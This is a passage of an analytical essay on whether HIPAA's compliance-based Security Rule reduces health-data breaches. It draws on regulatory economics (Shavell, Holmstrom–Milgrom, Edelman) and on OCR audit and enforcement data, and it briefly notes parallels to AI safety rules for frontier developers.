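# Does compliance-based regulation improve security? The evidence from HIPAA and what it implies for AI safety rules

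## What HIPAA requires, and the difference between compliance-based and outcome-based rules

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main United States federal law on the privacy and security of medical records. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has written several rules under it. The Privacy Rule limits who may see and share patient information, and the Security Rule requires organisations that hold this information electronically to protect it. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces both.

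The Security Rule requires a hospital to assess the dangers to its patient data in a written *risk analysis* and take reasonable steps to address what it finds. It does not require the hospital to buy any particular product or keep the number of break-ins below a limit. Does requiring a risk analysis make a hospital less likely to be hacked?

*Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* (Wasserman and Wasserman, 2022) describes how an attack usually runs. The intruder gets into the network, often because an employee clicked a link in a fake email. He looks for user accounts, medical records, billing data and connected devices, then picks a database and studies its normal traffic to avoid being noticed. Finally, he steals the records or locks them. A risk analysis doesn't interrupt any of these steps by itself. It helps if it leads the hospital to make changes, such as removing administrator rights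 from accounts that don't need them or training staff to spot fake emails. If nobody acts on it, the hospital has spent money without improving its security.

*Compliance-based* rules like these judge an organisation by whether it took the required steps, whatever the result. *Outcome-based* rules instead attach consequences to a measured result or to harm done. HIPAA is mostly compliance-based, with a small outcome-based component added in 2009.

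### How the rules grew

The 1996 Act allowed HHS to charge up to $100 for a violation and up to $25,000 a year for all violations of the same requirement, according to HHS's *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019). HHS published the Security Rule in February 2003 and gave most organisations until 20 April 2005 to comply, with an extra year for small health plans. The rule applied to *covered entities*, meaning health care providers, health plans, and clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another.

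The most visible change made by the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH), which Congress passed in February 2009 as part of the economic stimulus package, was a duty to report breaches. Under the U.S. Code, a covered entity that discovers a breach of "unsecured" health information must notify each person whose information it believes the breach exposed. It must also tell HHS and, in some cases, the news media, according to Northern Michigan University's compliance summary, *Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009*. OCR lists breaches that affect 500 or more people (*large breaches*) on a public website, the *breach portal*, and researchers draw many of their breach statistics from it.

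HITECH also raised the fines and ordered audits. The one-sentence audit provision, in the U.S. Code's *Audits* (2020), requires the Secretary of HHS to "provide for periodic audits" to ensure that organisations comply. Congress did not specify the number, frequency or method of these audits.

The remaining gap was that the Security Rule at first bound hospitals' contractors only through their contracts, even though a billing company or data-storage firm may hold the records of dozens of hospitals. HITECH extended HIPAA's coverage to these *business associates*, and HHS wrote their direct liability into the regulations with the Omnibus Rule of January 2013. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative safeguards* (2010) opens with what "a covered entity must" do, and the same section now binds "a covered entity or business associate".

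*The Security Snooze Button* (2026), from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health record software, points out that the Security Rule is still largely the 2003 rule with the 2013 additions. HHS proposed a more prescriptive rewrite in January 2025 but has put it off until at least July 2027. Because the rule has changed so little, studies from 2008 and 2024 concern nearly the same security duties, which makes them easier to compare, though the penalties and the reporting of breaches changed in between.

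### What a hospital has to do

The current text is in *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. Its core, section 164.308(a)(1) of title 45, includes two adjacent duties. One is risk analysis, which requires an organisation to make an "accurate and thorough" study of the dangers to the electronic patient data it holds and of the weak points in how it protects them. The assessment must cover confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody tampers with it) and availability (staff can get at it when they need it). It must therefore cover ransomware, which locks a hospital out of its own records, as well as theft.

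The risk-management duty requires an organisation to put in place measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level". The same paragraph of the rule requires it to punish staff who break its security policies and to review its system logs regularly.

A hospital's obligations depend almost entirely on what is "reasonable and appropriate", and the hospital makes that judgement first. It must consider its size, complexity and capabilities, its existing technical infrastructure, the cost of the measures, and the probability and seriousness of the risks. Suppose a hospital finds that its clinic laptops hold patient records and that an old scanner runs software the maker no longer updates. It encrypts the laptops, which is cheap, and moves the scanner to a separate network because a new one would cost too much. That would probably satisfy the rule. A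 small rural hospital with no network engineer might leave the scanner where it is, and whether this is lawful depends on whether OCR, if it investigates, finds the judgement reasonable.

The rule doesn't prescribe a form or scoring method for the risk analysis, or a fixed interval for repeating it. A hospital doesn't have to send its analysis to OCR for approval. It must keep its security documents for six years, review them "periodically", and update them when its operations or environment change.

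Below these general duties the rule has a list of more specific safeguards, and it sorts them into *required* and *addressable*. A hospital must implement a required safeguard. With an addressable one it has to follow a procedure:

- It assesses whether the safeguard is reasonable and appropriate in its own environment.
- If so, it implements the safeguard.
- If not, it documents why not, and implements an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable and appropriate.

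An addressable measure is not optional, but a hospital can sometimes lawfully go without it. The table at the end of the rule has 42 entries, 20 required and 22 addressable. The required ones tend to be administrative, such as the risk analysis, a named security official, written contracts with business associates, and plans for backup and disaster recovery. Many of the measures that a security engineer would start with are addressable, including password management, protection from malicious software and automatic logoff. Encryption is addressable for both stored data and data in transit.

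Encryption shows how a hospital can comply with HIPAA without being more secure than one that doesn't. Suppose two hospitals use identical unencrypted laptops. One has documented why neither encryption nor any alternative was reasonable for it, and OCR accepts the reasoning. The other never considered the matter. Only the second has broken the rule, but a thief who steals a laptop from either hospital can read the records. The defence of the scheme is that hospitals that consider encryption will more often adopt it, which can be tested with data.

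### Fines and how OCR applies them

HITECH replaced the flat $100 fine with four tiers based on how much the violator was at fault. The amounts below come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), which took effect on 28 January 2026. The White House budget office has since cancelled a further adjustment (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*), so these amounts still apply. The yearly cap applies to all violations of the same provision in one calendar year.

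| Degree of fault | Minimum per violation | Maximum per violation | Yearly cap, 2026 rule | Yearly cap, 2019 policy (before inflation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not have known with reasonable diligence | $145 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, no wilful neglect | $1,461 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
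| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

The last two columns differ because HHS has read the same statute in two ways. In 2009 it found the penalty provisions of HITECH contradictory and applied the highest cap, then $1.5 million, to every tier. It kept that reading in the 2013 rule, although some commenters objected that it made the lower caps meaningless. In April 2019 HHS decided that the better reading gave each tier its own cap, and announced that it would enforce the law that way until further notice, but it has never changed the regulation to match. The consulting firm Mercer, in *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026), calls the omission curious and would like HHS to clear it up.

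If the 2019 policy's lower caps have risen with inflation in step with the top one, they are now roughly $37,000, $146,000 and $365,000. A hospital that had no risk analysis for a year, for an excusable reason, would then face at most about $146,000 for that failure under the policy, compared with about $2.2 million under the regulation as printed. In the lowest tier, the yearly cap is smaller than the maximum for a single violation. The caps apply separately to each provision and each year, so a hospital that breaks several provisions, or one provision over several years, can owe more than a single cap.

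Cases do not normally end in full penalties. OCR opens cases after complaints, breach reports, news stories and referrals from other agencies, and HHS's *Enforcement Data* describes how it resolves them. OCR closes some cases without investigating and gives technical advice in others. When it investigates and finds fault, it gets the organisation to change its policies, training or safeguards. In settlements, OCR accepts a percentage of the penalty it could have imposed and requires the organisation to spend money on fixing the causes, under a corrective action plan that OCR monitors. Most investigations can take several years.

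The penalty tiers are based on how much an organization is at fault for failing to do what the rule requires. A hospital can violate the Security Rule without having a breach, for example by never doing a risk analysis, and it can lose a million records to a skilled intruder without violating the rule if it did everything reasonable to protect them. But a breach report is one of the things that can prompt an OCR investigation, so in practice outcomes partly determine which hospitals have to produce their paperwork, even though OCR then judges them on process.

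### Kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether government intervenes when an organisation plans, acts, or produces outputs. Some outputs, such as pollution or accidents, affect other people. Adding liability and disclosure gives five kinds of rule that a government might apply to a hospital.

A *prescriptive* rule, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", intervenes when the organisation acts and specifies the safeguard to install. An example is "Every laptop that holds patient records must have an encrypted disk", which an inspector can check in minutes. But the same safeguard may cost one organisation far more than it is worth and be too little for another, and a rule that requires today's technology removes the incentive to look for something better.

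A *management-based* rule applies at the planning stage, requiring an organisation to assess its own risks, write a plan and, usually, follow it. HIPAA's requirement that hospitals analyse their risks is an example. The main argument for this approach is that a hospital knows its own systems better than regulators do, and a duty to look for problems may turn up fixes it would not otherwise have looked for. Managers may also find rules they wrote themselves more reasonable, and obey them more.

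A *performance limit* sets a required result and lets the organisation choose how to meet it. A regulator might, for example, cap the share of staff who click on a simulated phishing email. When researchers sent fake phishing emails to staff at six US hospitals between 2011 and 2018, employees clicked on 14.2% of them on average, according to Wasserman and Wasserman. A limit of 5% would let a hospital use training, better filters or any other method. It would also reward a hospital for sending its staff test emails that are easy to spot, so the regulator would have to write the emails itself. A limit on actual breaches would measure the harm more directly but has a worse flaw, because a hospital that fails to notice an intruder scores better than one that detects the intrusion.

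Under *liability*, the organisation pays for the harm it causes, and no regulator needs to approve anything beforehand. In 2018 a phishing attack on Baylor Medical in Texas exposed the personal data of 47,000 patients. Strict liability would make a hospital in that position pay for its patients' losses from the breach, however good its risk analysis was. If courts instead ask whether the hospital took reasonable care, its precautions matter again, and liability resembles a compliance-based rule that a judge applies after the event. Coglianese and Lazer mention liability only in passing, as something that sometimes fails to make firms behave as society would want.

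*Disclosure* rules require an organisation to tell people something, as HITECH's breach notification rule does in health care. Coglianese and Lazer would classify such a rule by its purpose. If it is meant to make managers pay attention, it is an elementary form of management-based regulation, whereas if it is meant to inform patients, information is the goal itself. For the question of breaches, the rule's trigger matters more than its purpose. A hospital has to send notification letters because a breach happened, whatever it had done beforehand, so breach notification belongs with outcome-based rules such as liability and performance limits.

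Coglianese and Lazer argue that a performance limit works where the government can measure outputs cheaply, and that a prescriptive rule works where the regulated organisations are similar and their technology changes slowly. The theoretical case for management-based rules is strongest where neither condition holds.

Health data security fits that description fairly well. HIPAA applies the same rule to a dentist with two computers and a national insurer, attack methods change from year to year, and nobody can directly observe how secure a hospital is. But some safeguards, such as encrypting laptops, make sense for nearly every organisation that holds patient data, and a prescriptive rule would work for those.

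The Security Rule is mainly management-based, with a few prescriptive items such as a unique login for each user, and since 2009 a disclosure duty has applied alongside it. One phrase reads like an outcome-based rule, since organisations must "ensure" the confidentiality, integrity and availability of all their electronic patient data. But the rule's next paragraph lets them use any measures that implement the standards reasonably and appropriately, which makes the duty one of process again. The legal scholar David Thaw classifies HIPAA the same way in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014), as a regime in which firms develop and follow their own plans within general guidelines. He adds that industry helped write those guidelines, and chief information security officers he interviewed described taking part in the process that led to the Security Rule.

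Thaw also shows that the categories overlap. State breach-notification laws are disclosure rules, but they include a "safe harbor" that exempts organisations that used a particular safeguard, typically encryption. Companies encrypt their data to avoid having to notify people, so the disclosure law in effect prescribes encryption. HITECH's notification duty works similarly, since it covers only "unsecured" information. A hospital may therefore decide under the Security Rule that encryption is not reasonable for it, and then have to pay for notifications under HITECH after a breach. Any fall in breaches after 2009 could come from the Security Rule or the notification duty, and researchers have to separate the two effects before crediting the risk analysis.

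Recent AI safety laws have a similar form. They require frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models) to report serious incidents and to write and follow a safety framework that describes how they will assess and limit severe risks.

Management-based rules differ in how much they require beyond a plan. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, described by Coglianese and Lazer, requires factories to plan reductions in their use of toxic substances but not to carry the plans out. HIPAA goes further by requiring organisations to manage the risks that their risk analysis identifies. US food safety rules go further still. Meat plants must analyse and control their hazards, and government inspectors may also sample the product, so a good plan does not protect a plant whose meat is contaminated. The Security Rule has no equivalent test of results. Coglianese and Lazer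 warn that firms will probably not carry out the expensive parts of their plans unless the regulator can make them take the public goal seriously in their planning and then act on the plans. OCR has to do this with documents that it mostly sees only after something has gone wrong.

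## Economic theory: when a mandate should reduce breaches and when it should produce paperwork

Whether a hospital carries out the expensive parts of its security plan depends partly on how much it could lose by skipping them. Economists compare the price of a safeguard with the losses it would prevent, which gives a formula for how large a penalty must be to make the safeguard worth buying.

### The basic calculation

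Suppose a safeguard, such as a system that detects intruders on a hospital's network, would cut the hospital's chance of a serious breach over the safeguard's life from 20% to 15%. Let d be the fall in probability (5 percentage points) and c the cost of the safeguard ($500,000). A breach costs the hospital L, which covers the investigation, the downtime and the patients who go elsewhere. With probability s, OCR also fines the hospital F.

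Without the safeguard, the hospital expects to lose 0.20 × (L + s × F). With it, the hospital expects to lose 0.15 × (L + s × F) and has also paid c. Buying the safeguard therefore saves it money if

d × (L + s × F) > c.

Patients bear a further harm, H, from fraud, embarrassment and the time they spend sorting things out. For society as a whole the fine drops out, because it only moves money from the hospital to the government. Society gains from the safeguard if

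d × (L + H) > c.

Suppose L is $4 million and H is $10 million. Without fines, the safeguard is worth 5% of $4 million, or $200,000, to the hospital, which declines to buy it. It is worth 5% of $14 million, or $700,000, to the hospital and its patients together, so buying it would benefit society. The hospital will buy it only if L + s × F reaches $10 million, so the expected penalty, s × F, must be at least $6 million. If OCR penalises 2% of breaches, F has to be $300 million. HIPAA's yearly cap is about $2.2 million per provision, and even if OCR fined every breached hospital that amount, the safeguard would be worth only about $310,000 to this hospital.

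These hypothetical figures show when a penalty could help. A hospital that would itself lose $10 million in a breach would buy the safeguard without a rule. Ransomware raises L because a hospital that can't open its records has to cancel appointments, so hospitals have a stronger private reason to defend against ransomware than against the quiet theft of patient data. If the safeguard cost $800,000, requiring hospitals to buy it would reduce breaches but waste money.

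### When the penalty depends on a document

So far the fine has depended only on the breach. But OCR judges hospitals on process, and a missing risk analysis is among the easiest failures to prove. Suppose OCR fines a breached hospital only if it has no risk analysis, and that writing one costs $20,000. The fine is still $300 million, and the chance of paying it is still 2%. The hospital now has four options.

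| What the hospital buys | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to the hospital, including fines | Expected cost to the hospital and patients, without fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $2.00 million | $2.80 million |
| Safeguard only | 15% | $2.00 million | $2.60 million |
| Document only | 20% | $0.82 million | $2.82 million |
| Both | 15% | $1.12 million | $2.62 million |

The hospital buys the document but not the safeguard. The document costs $20,000 and removes the whole expected fine of $1.2 million, while the safeguard removes only a quarter of it. Once the hospital has the document, the safeguard is again worth $200,000 to it, as it would be without fines. Doubling the fine makes no difference, because a hospital with the document doesn't pay it. The $20,000 doesn't make patients any safer.

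Hospitals also have the risk-management duty. Suppose OCR could tell after a breach that this duty called for the safeguard, and fined the hospital for not having it. Buying the safeguard would then remove the entire fine, so the expected penalty per breach would need to be only $1.5 million instead of $6 million. Changing only what OCR checks would therefore cut the required fine to a quarter of the earlier figure, though at a 2% chance of being fined it would still be $75 million.

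### Regulation before harm, liability after it

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether society should regulate a risky activity or make people pay for the harm they cause: how much the authorities know about the risk compared with the people creating it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

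He gave the mathematics in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). Each firm chooses an amount x to spend on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The ideal x minimises x + p(x) × h, so firms that could do more harm should spend more. Under liability, a firm instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the firm's assets. It spends too little if q is below 1 or its assets are below h. But a firm knows its own h, so more dangerous firms still tend to spend more.

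The regulator in the model doesn't know each firm's h, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a firm of average risk, which is too much for safer firms and too little for more dangerous ones. Regulation does better than liability when lawsuits are rare, firms have few assets, or firms are similar.

Shavell found that it is usually best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the more dangerous firms go beyond the standard for fear of being sued. If that fear is too weak to push any firm past the standard, liability adds nothing.

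Health data is a hard case for both liability and uniform standards. A patient whose identity is stolen may not know which of several leaks was responsible, so q is low, and the organisations holding the data vary too much for a uniform standard to fit them well. Management-based rules, like liability, let a hospital use its own knowledge to decide which measures are reasonable, but unless somebody checks its judgement, it is likely to weigh its own losses more heavily than its patients'.

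#### Firms that cannot pay

Raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay adds no deterrence. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If the hospital in the example could pay at most $50 million, a $300 million fine would deter it no more than a $50 million one. The safeguard would then be worth 5% of $5 million, or $250,000, to the hospital, which would still decline it.

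Insurance does not reliably fix this. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. When firms do insure, the effect on their precautions depends on what the insurer can verify. An insurer that can easily verify a safety device can tie the premium to it, which gives the firm good reason to install it. Training and vigilance are harder to verify, so insurance can make a firm less careful about them. A cyber insurer should therefore have more success getting hospitals to install encryption than getting them to read their logs.

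#### The cost of checking

*A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) uses the example of a restaurant to explain why liability costs less to enforce than regulation. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and cuts the long-run risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. Checking whether a restaurant has one costs $500. If inspectors visit restaurants at random and the fine is $100,000, a 2% chance of a visit is just enough to make the owner install sprinklers. Inspections then cost an average of $10 per restaurant. Under a negligence rule, a court checks for sprinklers only after a fire. An owner without them faces a 4% chance of paying $100,000, so he installs them. That lowers the chance of a fire to 1%, so checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. The negligence rule is cheaper because going without sprinklers raises the chance of being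 checked, which is not true of random inspections.

OCR gets some of this saving when a breach report prompts it to investigate, but the saving depends on a large sanction. If the most an owner could pay were $10,000, the threat of a suit would have an expected cost to him of only $400, and he wouldn't install the sprinklers. An inspector could still make him install them by visiting one restaurant in five, at an average cost of $100. Where penalties are small compared with the harm, as HIPAA's are in the hospital example, the theory favours routine inspection.

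Economists disagree about whether a firm that meets the regulatory standard should be safe from lawsuits. Shavell says no, because a court that looks only after harm can examine more aspects of a firm's conduct than a regulator can. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, reply that courts make mistakes, and that the risk of an undeserved judgment discourages firms from doing useful things. They would let compliance block a suit in some situations and only reduce the penalty in others. Their argument has some force for hospitals, whose work benefits many people besides themselves. But if a hospital can meet the standard by producing a document, protecting it from lawsuits gives it more reason to produce the document and less reason to invest in the safeguard itself.

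### Rewarding what can be measured

In the $20,000 example the paperwork was useless but harmless. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a reason paperwork could make security worse. They study an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking in favour of what the tests covered.

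In their main model, a worker has a single supply of effort to divide among tasks, and he puts it where it pays best. They apply this to a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, because a bonus would draw all the builder's attention to the deadline. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer wishes.

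A hospital's security staff are in a similar position. OCR can easily see whether a risk analysis exists and whether employees have signed their training forms, but not whether anyone carefully investigated a suspicious login. Staff do some of that investigative work anyway, because a breach would hurt the hospital, but a penalty for missing documents leads them to spend less time on it.

Whether this happens depends on how the two kinds of work interact. When the second task can't be measured at all and the worker does some of both, the best reward for the measured task has the same sign as

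B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the regulator may do best not to reward the documents if they have little value in themselves. If listing every computer in the hospital makes it easier to keep them all updated, C₁₂ is negative, and the regulator should reward the list more than its own value justifies. Both cases seem plausible, and we can't tell from the theory which is more common.

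Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to reduce the problem. One is to specify and monitor quality, which they say is why buyers of commercial buildings often write deadlines into contracts. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to someone else. Many hospitals could have a compliance officer write the documents while engineers run the defences. That protects the engineers' time, but they may never read the risk analysis. The model fits regulation imperfectly, since a hospital can respond to a new duty by hiring more people.

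### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman raised a related worry from her study of civil rights law, and her account doesn't assume that managers weigh costs and benefits. US law forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it didn't clearly define discrimination. According to a summary of her 1992 article on the episode page for *Organizations and Law*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, this left organisations to work out what the word meant and to measure their own compliance. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures.

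In her later book, Edelman (2016) describes how professionals inside companies interpret the law for their managers, these structures spread from one employer to the next, and judges come to defer to them as signs of compliance. An employer with a good complaint procedure on paper may then win a discrimination case without having changed how it promotes people.

"Reasonable and appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "discrimination", and industry helped shape HIPAA's guidelines from the start. If consultants sell hospitals a standard risk analysis, most hospitals buy it, and OCR gets used to accepting it, then the standard analysis becomes what the law means in practice. The deterrence formula treats the test for a fine as fixed, but on Edelman's account the regulated organisations gradually shape it. Larger fines wouldn't help much in that case. This can happen even if compliance officers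 sincerely believe that the standard analysis makes patients safer.

The analogy with discrimination is imperfect because a rejected job applicant often can't tell whether an employer discriminated, whereas a hospital that has had to announce three breaches will struggle to persuade anyone that its written policies work. Critics can also call any policy symbolic once it has failed, which makes the theory easy to apply too freely. Testing it requires a measure of what staff do that is separate from both the documents and the breaches.

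### What a hospital may learn from planning

The hospitals discussed so far all knew their own risks. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for requiring hospitals to look for their risks depends on some of them not knowing. The closest case in Shavell's model is an extension in which harm has two parts, one that only the firm knows and one that only the regulator knows. If firms underestimate the part only the regulator knows, they take too little care even when they would have to pay for all the harm, and the regulator can correct this by raising the standard. A required risk analysis instead makes the hospital find the information itself.

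Suppose the hospital has an old remote-access system that it could shut down for $40,000. It believes this would cut the chance of a breach by half a percentage point, which at L = $4 million is worth $20,000, so it leaves the system running. The true reduction is two points, worth $80,000. A $20,000 risk analysis that reveals this pays for itself, and the hospital shuts the system down without any threat of a fine.

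Learning of this kind corrects a hospital's mistakes about d and L. It doesn't make the hospital count H, so the hospital still won't buy the $500,000 safeguard, however good its analysis is. Such learning also requires an honest analysis. Under HIPAA's penalty tiers, a hospital that records a weakness and doesn't fix it can no longer say that it didn't know, which moves it towards the tiers for wilful neglect. This gives the hospital a reason either to fix the weakness or to write an analysis vague enough to leave it out.

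### Observations that would separate the accounts

| Account | What should happen after a mandate | Where the effect should be largest | Effect of a larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties tied to safeguards | More safeguards, fewer breaches | Hospitals with small losses of their own that can still pay a fine | Fewer breaches |
| Penalties tied to documents | More documents, with the same safeguards and breaches | Hospitals that had no documents | More documents |
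| Competing tasks | More documents, less unmeasured work, possibly more breaches | Hospitals where the same few people do both | Less unmeasured work |
| Symbolic compliance | Documents that look alike whatever the hospital's risks | Hospitals that rely most on outside compliance professionals | Little change in practice |
| Learning | Cheap fixes, fewer breaches | Hospitals that had never analysed their risks | Little change after an honest analysis |

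Reported breaches can rise because paperwork is crowding out security work. They can also rise for a while because a hospital that has learned about its own network is noticing intrusions it used to miss. Breach counts alone can't distinguish these causes, but evidence about which safeguards are running, or results from outsiders who try to break in, would.

Comparing compliant hospitals with non-compliant ones can also mislead, because a hospital with a large L has its own reasons to buy safeguards and may keep better documents too. Compliant hospitals could therefore have fewer breaches even if the mandate had no effect. Following the same hospitals before and after a rule applies to them is more informative, as is comparing organisations that had to comply at different dates. Small health plans, for example, got an extra year to comply with the Security Rule.

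Periods of weaker enforcement would also help show whether penalties drive spending on safeguards. If they do, hospitals should spend less when enforcement weakens. But a hospital that has found and shut down an old remote-access system has no reason to turn it back on.

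## Audit and enforcement records: how many organisations do what the rule asks, and what happens to those that do not

OCR usually sees a hospital's risk analysis only after a breach or a complaint, so its case files can't be used to estimate how many organisations have a proper one. That requires checking organisations chosen at random, which OCR did in 2016 and 2017. The *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2020) gives the results.

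### The 2016–2017 audits

OCR sorted covered entities into groups by type, size, location and ownership, drew 166 at random, and checked whether it was already investigating any of them. The 166 included 150 health care providers, of which 83 were practitioners' offices and 30 were hospitals or health systems. OCR then drew 41 business associates at random from lists the 166 provided.

The auditors worked from documents, which each organisation had ten business days to upload. OCR randomly assigned 63 of the covered entities to an audit of their security duties and the other 103 to an audit of privacy and breach notification. All 41 business associates had the security audit, which covered two duties, risk analysis and risk management. For risk analysis, OCR asked for the current and earlier versions, the procedures behind them, and evidence that the organisation kept them up to date.

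OCR then rated each organisation from 1 to 5 on each duty. A 1 or 2 meant the organisation fully or substantially met the requirements. A 3 meant an inadequate attempt, a 4 a negligible one, and a 5 no evidence of a serious attempt.

| Duty and group | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis, 63 covered entities | 0 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 14% |
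| Risk analysis, 41 business associates | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 17% |
| Risk management, 63 covered entities | 2 | 2 | 15 | 28 | 16 | 6% |
| Risk management, 41 business associates | 0 | 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 12% |

Eleven years after most organisations had to comply with the Security Rule, no covered entity in the sample earned a rating of 1 for its risk analysis. The sample is small, and if we treat it as a simple random sample, the true share of covered entities with an adequate analysis was probably between 8% and 25%. The figures also describe small practices better than hospitals, since probably only about 11 of the 63 were hospitals or health systems.

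OCR rated only the documents it received, so a clinic with well-run computers and no documents would get a 5. Some of the low ratings probably reflect confusion about the request. Of the 56 organisations that replied to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread the law or the request and had sent too little or nothing. But the documents OCR did receive don't suggest that many organisations had good analyses they didn't send. Some sent a description of a patient's prescription cover, or a page on which employees had signed a code of conduct. Others sent template manuals from an outside company, with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Many had paid a firm to do the analysis, and OCR found that these firms frequently failed to meet the requirements too.

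This partly matches Edelman's account of symbolic compliance, in which organisations adopt similar-looking structures and the authorities come to accept them. Organisations had the standard templates, but OCR didn't accept them.

Auditors also found some signs of learning. One small provider sent an inadequate risk analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a thorough one from 2015. Other organisations listed encryption in their plans for fixing problems but installed it very late or never. Coglianese and Lazer's warning that firms will skip the expensive parts of their own plans seems to fit these organisations.

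Organisations did better on duties that an outsider can easily check. In the other audit, about 73% of the 103 covered entities had posted their privacy notice on their websites properly or nearly properly, and 71% had told patients about small breaches on time. But only 35% had a notice that contained most of what the law requires.

### What OCR did with the results

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, concluded in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) that OCR had met HITECH's one-sentence requirement for periodic audits, but that the audits were too narrow to show whether patient data was safe. OCR's audit manual lists 180 requirements, and the 2016–2017 audits covered eight of them. Two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule, and OCR chose them because a pilot round covering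 115 organisations in 2011 and 2012 had found problems with both. Neither is a physical or technical safeguard, so the audits did not check whether an organisation restricted access to its records or logged who had opened them.

OCR identified serious problems at more than 70 organisations and opened follow-up reviews of three, only one of which concerned security. It didn't require the others to fix anything, and it had no measure of whether the audits improved security. It also never carried out the smaller set of full on-site audits it had planned.

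OCR replied that it lacked the money and staff to audit every provision or negotiate a settlement with every organisation that didn't comply. It described the audits as voluntary and meant to help, and feared that requiring organisations to correct problems would discourage them from taking part. It also argued that an organisation can choose to pay a penalty instead of correcting its deficiencies, and said it had asked Congress for the power to seek court orders. The Inspector General disagreed because paying a penalty doesn't release an organisation from the rules.

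OCR's point about money is serious, because a regulator that can afford only a few hundred document checks in a decade, in an industry with hundreds of thousands of organisations, can't inspect as routinely as Shavell's theory requires when penalties are small. In his restaurant example, inspectors had to visit one business in five.

It is unclear whether audits have resumed. OCR told the Inspector General that it planned more audits later in 2024, but then reported to Congress that it had started none that year because it lacked money. It has also announced on its website a round of 50 audits for 2024 and 2025, covering the provisions most relevant to hacking and ransomware. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's status page, OCR has carried out three of the four recommendations, including the one to cover physical and technical safeguards, but that might mean only that it has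 rewritten its audit plans. The fourth, to make sure organisations correct the problems auditors find, was closed unimplemented on 15 July 2026.

### From complaint to payment

Nearly all enforcement therefore starts with somebody reporting a problem. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) received 30,256 complaints in 2024 and closed 28,228, including some from earlier years, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. It closed 62% without investigating, for instance because HIPAA didn't cover the organisation or the conduct, and answered another 33% with technical advice. It investigated the remaining 1,370. About half of those investigations ended with the organisation correcting something, and about half found too little evidence of a violation. Nine complaint cases ended in a payment.

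OCR handles most breaches through compliance reviews, which it can open without a complaint. In 2024 it opened one for every reported large breach, and these made up 663 of its 730 new reviews. It closed 797 reviews that year. The organisation took corrective action in 670 of them (84%), and 13 ended in a payment.

The 22 payments came to $9.9 million. HHS counts 152 cases that ended in a settlement or penalty between April 2003 and October 2024, worth $144.9 million in total. The insurer Anthem paid $16 million of that in a single settlement in 2018.

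According to OCR's summaries, seven of the 22 cases concerned privacy, mostly patients who had to wait months for their own records. The other 15 concerned security, and in 14 of those OCR found that the organisation had not done an adequate risk analysis. The exception was Providence Medical Institute in California, where attackers locked the servers with ransomware three times in two months. OCR faulted it for lacking a contract with a business associate and for weak control over who could access its systems.

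OCR also cited a failure to reduce risks to a reasonable level in only 3 of the 15 security cases. It has mostly penalised missing risk analyses, although the audits had found adequate risk management even less often than adequate risk analysis. This is probably partly because a missing analysis is easier to prove, and partly because an organisation that never listed its risks can't easily show which of them it failed to reduce.

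### The Risk Analysis Initiative

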